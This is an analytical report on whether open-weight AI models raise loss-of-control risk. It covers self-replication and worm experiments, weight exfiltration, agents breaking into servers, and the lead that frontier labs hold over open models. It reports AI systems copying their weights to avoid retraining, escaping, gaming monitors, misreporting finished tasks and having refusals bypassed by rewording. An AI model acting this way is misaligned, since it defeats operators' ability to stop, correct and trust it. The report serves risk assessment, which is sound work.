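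The ability to recall a model matters most when a danger is discovered late. In September, OpenAI discovered that an assumption in its safety case was false, and it paused its most capable models. A developer that made the same discovery after publishing the weights could stop work on its next model, but it could not stop others from using the current one. Deleting an operator's copy of the weights might not deprive a runaway agent of them, since the agent could download them again. Replication tests address the separate question of whether the agent could then keep itself running.

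An attentive operator can still switch off a misbehaving agent on a single computer. The lost safeguards matter when the operator is absent, careless or deceived, or when the agent has already reached other machines.

### Whether alignment from pretraining survives later training

Much of this would be less worrying if developers could publish models whose good behaviour survived later changes by other people. Most safety training happens in post-training, when a developer turns a model into a usable assistant after pretraining it on an enormous body of text. According to research that *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises, further fine-tuning rapidly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, but behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust.

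In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could make use of this. They trained several models from scratch, varying only the material about AI in the training text. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, about 1 per cent of the text, reduced the rate to 9 per cent.

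The difference persisted after both models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the other model 9 per cent. Developers may not have to start from scratch to get this benefit, since adding the documents only in the last tenth of initial training produced most of it.

The improvement also lasted through harmless further training, which is encouraging for operators who adapt a model in good faith. But it did not protect against emergent misalignment, the effect seen in the insecure-code experiment. The method therefore seems to help with only some accidental changes, and it offers no assurance against deliberate tampering.

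The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so they were well behind the frontier, and they were tested on choices between two written options, which are a poor substitute for hours of work with real tools. Tice and colleagues also left out the kind of reinforcement learning that frontier developers use, a stage in which OpenAI's agents seem to have developed some of their worst behavior.

If the result holds for larger models, it is only partly reassuring. A developer that puts good material into pretraining could publish a model that is harder to damage by accident. But if a developer relies on post-training alone, later training may pull the published model back towards its earlier tendencies, which were poor for the ordinary model in this experiment.

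### Why one framework leaves loss of control out

Tse and colleagues cite much of the evidence on tampering but reach a different judgement about loss of control. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights, jointly produced their framework. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves loss of control and broader systemic risks for later, because they see "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates these relative to proprietary release". They intend to add both if such evidence appears.

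Tse and colleagues accept that an AI system might escape human control, but doubt that publishing its weights makes this more likely than offering it as a closed service. The escapes that became known in 2026 support their view because they involved models from leading labs, although accidents elsewhere are less likely to become known. Their framework lists the developer's loss of visibility among the dangers of misuse, but the same loss also prevents the developer from seeing accidents.

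They do not say what evidence would change their minds. The most direct evidence would be an experiment comparing one model as a closed service with all its safeguards and as people actually run it after release, with some ordinary fine-tuning and no filters. Researchers could count how often each version evades monitoring or ignores an instruction to stop. A real incident would also count if an open-weight agent kept going against its operator's wishes and a developer with central control could have stopped it. It would also be relevant if operators of open models gave their agents wider permissions than a lab's customers do, or watched them less closely.

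OpenAI's repeat of the ExploitGym test comes fairly close to the experiment. The system prompt and software that sharply reduced the attacks are separate from the weights, so an operator can leave them out. This supports the view that open release could make loss of control more likely, but does not settle the matter. OpenAI was testing its own models on an unusual task, and the operator of an open-weight model could add similar protection.

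The disagreement is also partly about labels. Tse and colleagues count as accidents the erosion of safety training through harmless fine-tuning and the spread of flaws such as an ability to game monitoring. If an agent with that flaw acted against its operator's wishes and the operator could not stop it, most people would call it loss of control. The framework also adopts a set of "red lines", outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from a companion document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Some of these concern loss of control, and a developer is supposed to suspend the release of any model that crosses one. So although the framework does not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse, it still treats it as a reason not to release a model.

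Under the framework, an open model should count as dangerous for misuse at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and its developer should test the most harmful version that a well-resourced attacker could make from it. The developer publishes the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable, and restricts access or releases the model in stages if the risk is tolerable only with precautions. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It gave vetted security partners access first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

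Z.ai has an obvious interest in a narrow account of the risks that open release makes worse. Its documentation for GLM-4.5, a 2025 model, mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. But the company has now endorsed recommendations that could delay its own releases, which a purely self-serving document would not include.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to this framework than to the open-models position. It treats the easy removal of safeguards mainly as a misuse problem, and its chapter on loss of control does not single out open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly discusses open weights in connection with misuse, and loss of control in connection with the automation of AI development. Both documents are good evidence of where experts currently expect each danger to arise,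 but neither bases its division on a test of whether releasing a model's weights affects control.

Unlike Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explicitly connects inherited flaws in open models to loss of control. It also warns about judging releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Each release may look acceptable by this standard while the total risk grows substantially. Tse and colleagues agree, and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The same reasoning applies to loss of control, because a new open model may add little risk if a similar one is already public, but it still adds to the stock of capable models that no one can recall or patch everywhere.

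## Whether open models can copy themselves and keep running without an operator

An operator cannot stop an agent by switching off a computer once the agent has set up copies of itself on machines the operator does not control. Such autonomous replication is therefore the most direct way for an open-weight model to end up without an operator. By late 2026, open-weight models had copied themselves from computer to computer in laboratory tests, breaking into each machine along the way, but nobody had shown that the copies could survive attempts to remove them.

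### Four abilities, one of them unnecessary

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, divides autonomous replication into four abilities. Publishing a model's weights makes one of them unnecessary, because the model no longer has to copy its weights off the developer's servers.

| Ability | What the agent has to do | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain resources | Get the money or computing power to run new copies | Very little |
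| Obtain the weights | Get its own weights out of the place where its developer guards them | Nothing is left to do, because anyone can download them |
| Run on new computers | Install the model and its software on another machine and start it | It gets easier, because the software is usually public too |
| Persist | Keep access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control | The developer has no power over the copies, so others must find each one |

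For a closed model, getting hold of the weights is a serious obstacle. The models that AISI tested struggled against realistic defences around the weights, and an agent that works through a developer's service has no access to its own. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents noticed their model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of copying the weights from the machine they were on, although nobody had suggested this.

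### Experiments up to May 2026

Researchers at Fudan University made an early claim of self-replication in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (December 2024), which reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and one from Alibaba, had each produced a working, separate copy of themselves. The obvious criticism is that the models started with access to their own files and to the place where the copy would go, so they mostly had to copy a very large file and start a program. That takes some competence, but a model doesn't have to break into a system, spend money or conceal anything. Air and colleagues make the same point about a 2025 follow-up from Fudan, in which a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

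RepliBench covered much more of the problem but tested the pieces separately. AISI ran seven leading models on 20 families of tasks, such as signing up for a cloud account or copying weights past security measures. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine families when only the hardest versions were counted. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They never passed a bank-style identity check, and they had trouble setting up agents that would keep running.

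AISI concluded that a model that cannot do all these tasks probably cannot replicate, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together. The scores may also be too low, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not attempted, and others noticed that the setting was simulated and refused to continue. In AISI's later measurements, which Air and colleagues cite, the success rate on replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

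Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research lab, then tested breaking in and copying as a single task. They told an agent to break into a server with one easily exploited flaw and install a model's weights, the software that runs them and the agent program. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries. Qwen3.5-122B, an Alibaba model with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, or 19 per cent. The newer and much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of 48, or 33 per cent.

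The best-known figure from this work is the 81 per cent success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. Opus could not access its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which succeeded 33 per cent of the time. Neither model replicated itself, so these runs measured how well a closed model can set up an open one on somebody else's server. This also matters for the view that loss of control is mainly a problem for labs, because an agent that escaped a lab's control could leave a model running without stealing its own weights. The lab could not shut down that open-weight model even if it cut off the agent.

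Air and colleagues conclude that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4. The comparison is loose, because GPT-5.4 had to transfer a much larger model and 16 successes in 48 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent. The trend is harder to dispute, because Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs on the same task, and Opus 4.6 came out only nine months later.

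The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one run, they gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Each found and exploited a different flaw, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had set up every machine to find the next one under the same name, and they stopped the run after the third copy. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 per cent for the second copy in a chain and 6 per cent for the third, again leaving out refusals. Most attempts to extend a chain failed, but an agent that nobody interrupts can try again.

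### Worms and household devices

A worm is malware that copies itself between machines. Ordinary worms carry a fixed method of attack, so patching the flaw they exploit stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one that uses an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine it encounters, and that runs the model on hardware it has taken over. They tested it in fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, and it reached as many as seven generations, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It also used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended.

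Machines with suitable chips could do the reasoning for copies on weaker ones, so a worm like this might survive the loss of the server it started from. But Guan and colleagues deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to make the worm hard to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also notes that patching, isolating infected machines and revoking stolen passwords still stop it from spreading. The public version of the paper leaves out parts of the agent's design, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) noted. This is sensible, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

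On 12 October 2026 two Anthropic researchers considered whether such a worm could do without powerful chips altogether. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Three experiments support this:

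- A model with 9 billion parameters managed to get a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.
- Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, ran across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second. The researchers had divided up the model and installed it themselves.
- On a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, an agent had to find the other machines, transfer a model to each and start it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

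GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It spread a different model, with 8 billion parameters, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The devices also accepted connections without a login, which is why Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. They say, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

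Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread and that the researchers had left the devices open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said that even so it had not shown what the headline claimed. He is right on the last point. The model in charge never left its server, and the small models it installed could not have continued without it, since models of that size handled individual steps but could not carry out a sequence of them.

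Anthropic's experiments are still informative about whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar and much weaker hardware. Palisade had already shown a model breaking into servers and copying itself onto them in full, but those servers had powerful chips. Small models also did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones, with their success rate at setting up a model rising from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent afterwards. A population of copies might therefore become more capable as it spreads, even if nobody retrains the model.

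Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Such a model would pass the same simplified test, but that would not show it could spread through other people's homes.

### What the tests leave out

All these experiments used easier targets than most real ones. Palisade's servers had a single simple flaw and no intrusion detection, and the passwords needed to take over the machine were stored where a successful intruder would find them. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues defend using easy targets by arguing that hacking ability is advancing anyway and that their contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into real production servers, which supports the first point, but those agents ran on a leading lab's models and were deployed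 in very large numbers.

None of the copies had to pay for their computers, either. By Palisade's figures, renting a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. A rogue agent that rents its hardware would have to earn that much for each copy, through work or fraud, and get past providers' identity checks. An agent that takes over other people's machines would not pay rent but would have to keep the owners from noticing.

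Whether an agent could keep its copies running undetected is largely untested. Air and colleagues point out that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company needs 10 days to detect an intruder. That comparison makes the agent seem harder to detect than it is, because an intruder who reads a few files is much less conspicuous than one who transfers 119 gigabytes, the size of Qwen3.5-122B, and then keeps an expensive chip busy around the clock. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and heavy chip use are routine at organisations that work with AI. This is true, and those organisations are also the ones with the right hardware. An experiment with defenders actively looking for the copies would help to settle the question, but no published test has included them.

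Hardware may be the tightest limit at present. Few internet-accessible servers have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that are also exploitable. Nolan writes that some leading closed models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, which confines them to data centres. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a top-end consumer graphics card, so more machines could run it.

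Household devices are far more numerous, but a model small enough to fit on one is not yet capable enough to replicate on its own. Saxton put a Google model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer that runs the lights and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Splitting a better model across many devices makes it very slow. At 0.39 tokens a second, an agent that has to write 100,000 tokens to complete a task needs about three days. For now, the models best able to replicate are too large for most of the machines they might reach.

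### How large a population could become

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) is an early analysis of what might happen if agents overcame these obstacles. As Air and colleagues summarise it, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. On that account, the size of a rogue population depends on how quickly the agents gain computing power and how quickly people can take it away.

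Later experiments mostly change the first part. They show agents taking over hardware instead of buying it, so a rogue population would not necessarily need an income. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional infection at zero. The experiments also show copying working from start to finish, which was still largely conjecture in 2024. They add very little about how well copies would evade shutdown.

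Palisade has published a simulator of worst-case growth, which is described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. A simpler calculation is enough to see what matters. Suppose there are 100 copies at the start, that their number would double every *T* days if nobody interfered, and that defenders remove a fixed share *r* of them each day. After *t* days the number of copies is

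100 × 2^(*t*/*T*) × (1 − *r*)^*t*

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. The table uses three days, with ten days for comparison. Both figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured a doubling time outside a laboratory.

| Doubling time | Share removed each day | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | None | 102,400 | 107 billion |
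| 3 days | 10% | about 4,300 | about 8.2 million |
| 3 days | 25% | 18 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 days | None | 800 | 51,200 |
| 10 days | 10% | 34 | 4 |

The copies would run out of vulnerable machines long before they reached 107 billion, so exponential growth cannot be extrapolated for three months without accounting for the supply of machines. The rate at which defenders remove copies matters just as much. Removing 10 per cent of the copies each day would eliminate a population that doubles every ten days, but would only slow the growth of one that doubles every three days. To shrink the faster-growing population, defenders would have to remove more than about 21 per cent of it daily, compared with about 7 per cent for the slower one.

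A fixed rate is a simplification. One patch, or one internet provider blocking the traffic between copies, might eliminate most of a population in a day. The remaining copies would be the hardest to find, so the share removed each day would probably fall. Either way, in the fast example, defenders who do nothing for the first month have to deal with a thousand times as many copies as there were at the start.

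The number of copies is a poor measure of what they could do. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than 2 million machines at its peak, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers. With 15 devices per copy, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. 华尔街见闻 puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, equivalent to 40 H100 chips (a common data-centre model). But at the speed Anthropic measured, the total would be about 52,000 tokens a second, or 26 chips on the same basis. Anyone could rent that many for roughly $65 to $105 an hour at Palisade's prices.

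So even a model that copied itself very successfully across household devices would have very little computing power compared with the leading labs, which could devote far more to defence. It could not do serious AI research. It might still do considerable damage, as ordinary networks of hijacked devices do without any intelligence, and it would be troublesome to eradicate because it has no central server to shut down. Copies running on stolen data-centre chips would be fewer but individually much more capable. That is probably the more worrying case, though the chips' owners would have more reason to notice.

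### Ability without inclination

In the experiments on spreading between machines, researchers told the agents to spread. The evidence on whether a model would do so unprompted is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. In other work from 2024, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their developer would replace them. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. Researchers constructed the situations in all of these studies. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the models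 it tested became much more able to replicate.

Air and colleagues expect this to change as developers train agents for longer tasks, because an agent that survives and controls more resources is more likely to finish them. The argument is theoretical, but an agent could copy itself without wanting to survive. It might do so just to finish a slow job faster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 for an equally mundane reason, a test score.

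A model's own inclination to copy itself matters less when its weights are open, because an operator can give it that goal. Outside experts who discussed Palisade's results in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals automating known hacking techniques than about an AI escaping control on its own. A model's refusals are a weak barrier to such misuse. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its first 124 runs, usually on the grounds that it had no permission to access the server. Rewording the request could get around these refusals, and someone who had modified the model to remove them would not need to reword it.

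Each copy in Palisade's chain passed on the original prompt without further input from the people who wrote it. If a criminal launched a worm like that, the copies would keep running even if the criminal later wanted to stop them or was arrested. A model with this ability could turn a stunt like ChaosGPT into loss of control without being misaligned.

Developers have stopped treating the ability to self-replicate as a reason to hold a model back. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. This may be defensible for a closed model, whose developer can watch for attempts, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to test for the ability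 before release.

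## How much warning the labs' lead gives

The view that loss of control is mainly a problem for AI labs depends on a danger appearing inside a lab some time before it appears in a model that anyone can download. The capability lag is the part of that time that outsiders can measure, and most estimates from 2026 put it between two and eight months. How much of that time is useful as warning depends on how quickly the lab notices the danger, tells others and persuades them to act.

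### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well on the same set of tests and counting the time between the two releases. In early 2025, *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* relied on an estimate of about one year, with a range of 5 to 22 months, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI expected the lag to shrink. In October 2025 it found an average lag of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and in May 2026 it reported an average of four months for the period since January. The one-year estimate came from a different method, which may explain some of the drop.

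*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open releases, which trailed by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3), show no clear trend.

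Hacking ability is more relevant to loss of control than a general capability score, because a runaway agent would probably have to break into computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range. The best open-weight model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though some models' scores come from only a few tests (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

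AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap had "broadly held" by December. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. That is a lag of about five months, measured to the publication of Kimi's weights.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the labs' lead depend a lot on the method, as several groups' tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 show. Both were among the best open-weight models when they came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models on an Artificial Analysis index. AISI gave the two models 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. Attacking the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared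 overall ability across its own set of tests.

| Lag in months | Artificial Analysis index | AISI, short hacking tasks | AISI, simulated network | CAISI, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | 5 | More than 7 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 | 4 | Just under 7 | About 6 |

The last figure for GLM-5.2 follows from CAISI's judgement that its overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. CAISI matched its hacking ability with that of a model from February 2026, so on these tests GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general ability. Given these conflicting results, dangerous abilities may not always arrive later than others.

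The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. If the questions are public, developers can train towards them, deliberately or not, and their models will look closer to the frontier than they are. Old tests become useless for comparing models once every model passes them, so SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, compared older models on the benchmarks that defined the state of the art at the time.

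Both models did worse on AISI's long task than on its short ones. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. But loss of control depends largely on the ability to sustain a long plan. None of these estimates measures how far open models lag in evading oversight or surviving attempts at removal. The nearest comparison is Palisade's replication test, in which a small open model did about as well as GPT-5.4, but the two models did not face quite the same task.

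Hardware requirements lengthen the lag for most people. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so very few operators could run it on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. For a danger that depends on thousands of cheap machines, this estimate is a better guide to the lag than Raschka's 64 days.

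All these figures measure gaps that have already closed. AISI warned in July that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

### Time that a capability spends inside a lab

The published lags are measured from the date a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their true lead may be longer. Nobody outside the labs knows how much longer, and the difference must vary from model to model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that took part in the July attack, so a lag measured from public release would never have included it.

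Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best example so far of a lab using its lead to give others time. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 as the first that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave access to trusted defenders instead of releasing the model generally, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind had arrived. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

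Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and five months may understate the lead, since Mythos Preview's score of 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was still five points above GLM-5.3's in October. But the defenders did have a head start of several months, and they used it to find and fix flaws. They could begin at once because this work didn't require the agreement of anyone who publishes models. The repairs also leave fewer openings for a runaway agent. Most other responses to loss of control would need far more people to cooperate.

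A lab's private lead gives no warning if the lab doesn't realise what its model can do or keeps that knowledge to itself. If the lead is six months, open-model developers may then spend those months catching up without knowing what their own models will soon be able to do.

### How much of the lead is usable

A simple sum shows how these delays combine:

usable time = months inside the lab + capability lag − months needed to recognise, disclose and act on the danger

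The labs' lead is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a lab and an open-weight model having it too. The lead is long enough if the response is in place before the open model arrives.

| Months | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab before release | 4 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Capability lag after release | 7 (Barry's upper figure for hacking) | 2 (Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
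| To recognise and disclose the danger | 1 (assumed) | 2.5 (the July incident, from first attempt to disclosure) |
| To act | 4 (assumed) | 12 (assumed) |
| **Usable time** | **6** | **−11.5** |

In the optimistic case, the response is ready six months before the open model arrives, but in the pessimistic case it comes almost a year after.

The time needed to act makes more difference than whether open models are three or seven months behind. With each case's other numbers unchanged, the optimistic case allows ten months for action and the pessimistic case allows about two weeks. If action took a year, even the optimistic case would fall short by two months.

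Assuming that legislation takes a year is not especially pessimistic. California's SB 53, which requires transparency from frontier developers but does not restrict releases, took about a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its entry into force in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. However, a developer willing to hold back its own weights can do so in a day, so the time needed depends on who has to act and whether they want to.

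The calculation also assumes that an open model becomes dangerous at the same level of capability as a closed one. It might become dangerous at a lower level, because nobody has to monitor it, or at a higher one, because its operators have less computing power than a lab.

### Distillation

The lag can shrink when a developer uses distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The weaker model learns to imitate good answers, so its developer doesn't have to work out how to produce them. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so competitors can't distill a model that a lab keeps internal. Once the lab releases the model publicly, anyone who can collect enough of its answers can do so.

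Imitation may transfer some abilities better than others. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. This could be because closed models' safeguards block their most dangerous answers, which leaves less for others to copy. If so, those safeguards would delay dangerous abilities in open models as well as directly preventing misuse.

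The labs' lead seems to have been short. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks within a few months. Developers can also train a model without help from a stronger one, using tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a working exploit.

### New abilities in models already released

A model's abilities can also grow after its weights are public. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with further post-training. The original developer did this work, but Kimi K3's weights were public, so another organisation with enough skill and computing power could have attempted something similar. A government that tested Kimi K3 in July and found its hacking ability tolerable would have learned little about how capable further training could make the same weights by autumn.

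Better elicitation, which means drawing out abilities a model already has, costs much less and can be as simple as letting the model work for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises an experiment with the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex, which could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran the tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours with no change to the weights. An estimate of the lag based on short runs might therefore miss abilities that an operator could find with longer ones.

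Low prices let an operator run an open model many times. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An operator could therefore make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts won't help much if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

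Warning time can also run out without a new model release, because people find new uses for models that are already available. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

### What faster progress does to a fixed lag

A three-month lag means a larger difference in capability when progress is fast. Epoch AI's average gap was about 7 index points, or three months, in October 2025 and 8 points, or four months, in May 2026, so the frontier was moving at a fairly steady pace on that measure. Raschka's figures suggest that it has since sped up. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best closed models rose from about 323 points in early June 2026 to about 337 at the start of September (14 points in 84 days), then to 368 by early December (31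 points in 93 days). These are only three readings, and a point at the top of the scale may not represent the same gain in capability as one lower down.

In one respect, faster progress supports the view that loss of control is mainly a problem for labs, because the leading models will be much stronger than an open model a few months behind. But it also leaves less time between early signs of trouble and serious danger. If, for illustration, a model had to gain another 10 points to go from causing minor incidents to causing severe ones, the frontier would cover that distance in 60 days at the summer's pace and in 30 days at the autumn's. A lab would have half as long to understand the minor incidents, even if open models stayed exactly three months behind.

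### Whether labs recognise and disclose danger

A lab's lead gives others warning only if the lab tells them what it has found. Dickson doubted in early 2025 that labs would, because they had become more secretive and more interested in profit. Even Anthropic, whose disclosure commitments were probably the strongest, promised only to publish summaries of its evaluations and safeguards for models it had deployed, not for models still in development.

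Dickson also doubted that people would agree on what they were seeing. Experiments had already produced models that schemed or tampered with their own rewards, but researchers disagreed about how worrying this was, and senior policymakers hardly reacted. Dickson quotes a related argument that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made in August 2024. Shlegeris was less sure than many people that evidence of a dangerously misaligned model would persuade developers to slow down or withdraw it. In the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, experts had failed to agree even on what the text said, so he thought they were unlikely to agree quickly on something as confusing as a model's intentions.

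The labs were more open about incidents in 2026 than Dickson expected. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, one day after linking the attack to its own runs, and in September it disclosed an escape that had done no real harm. Anthropic searched its old test runs for escapes, which a company determined to hide them would not have done.

Recognizing the problem took much longer. OpenAI's July disclosure came 8 days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. By then, 24 days had passed since an internal alert, which staff decided did not require stopping the run, and 74 days since an agent first tried to get online through the shared service. The early signs would have given the most warning, but OpenAI made them public only after the break-in had made their significance clear.

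The hijacked German wiki is another case in which an outsider noticed the problem while it was happening. An administrator in that position can see that something is wrong but may be unable to tell whose model is responsible or how capable it is, and so cannot warn anyone about the wider danger. The July attack also had a victim with a strong reason to investigate, and there would be no such victim if a model quietly undermined its own developer's safety research.

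OpenAI's pauses in August and September are some evidence against Shlegeris's doubt. A break-in at a real company was enough to make OpenAI slow down, even though people still disagreed about what the July agents had been trying to do. But these pauses were short and responded to limited harm. Shlegeris was asking whether a developer would give up a valuable model because of evidence that it was deeply misaligned. That would be a much larger sacrifice, and no lab has yet faced that choice in public.

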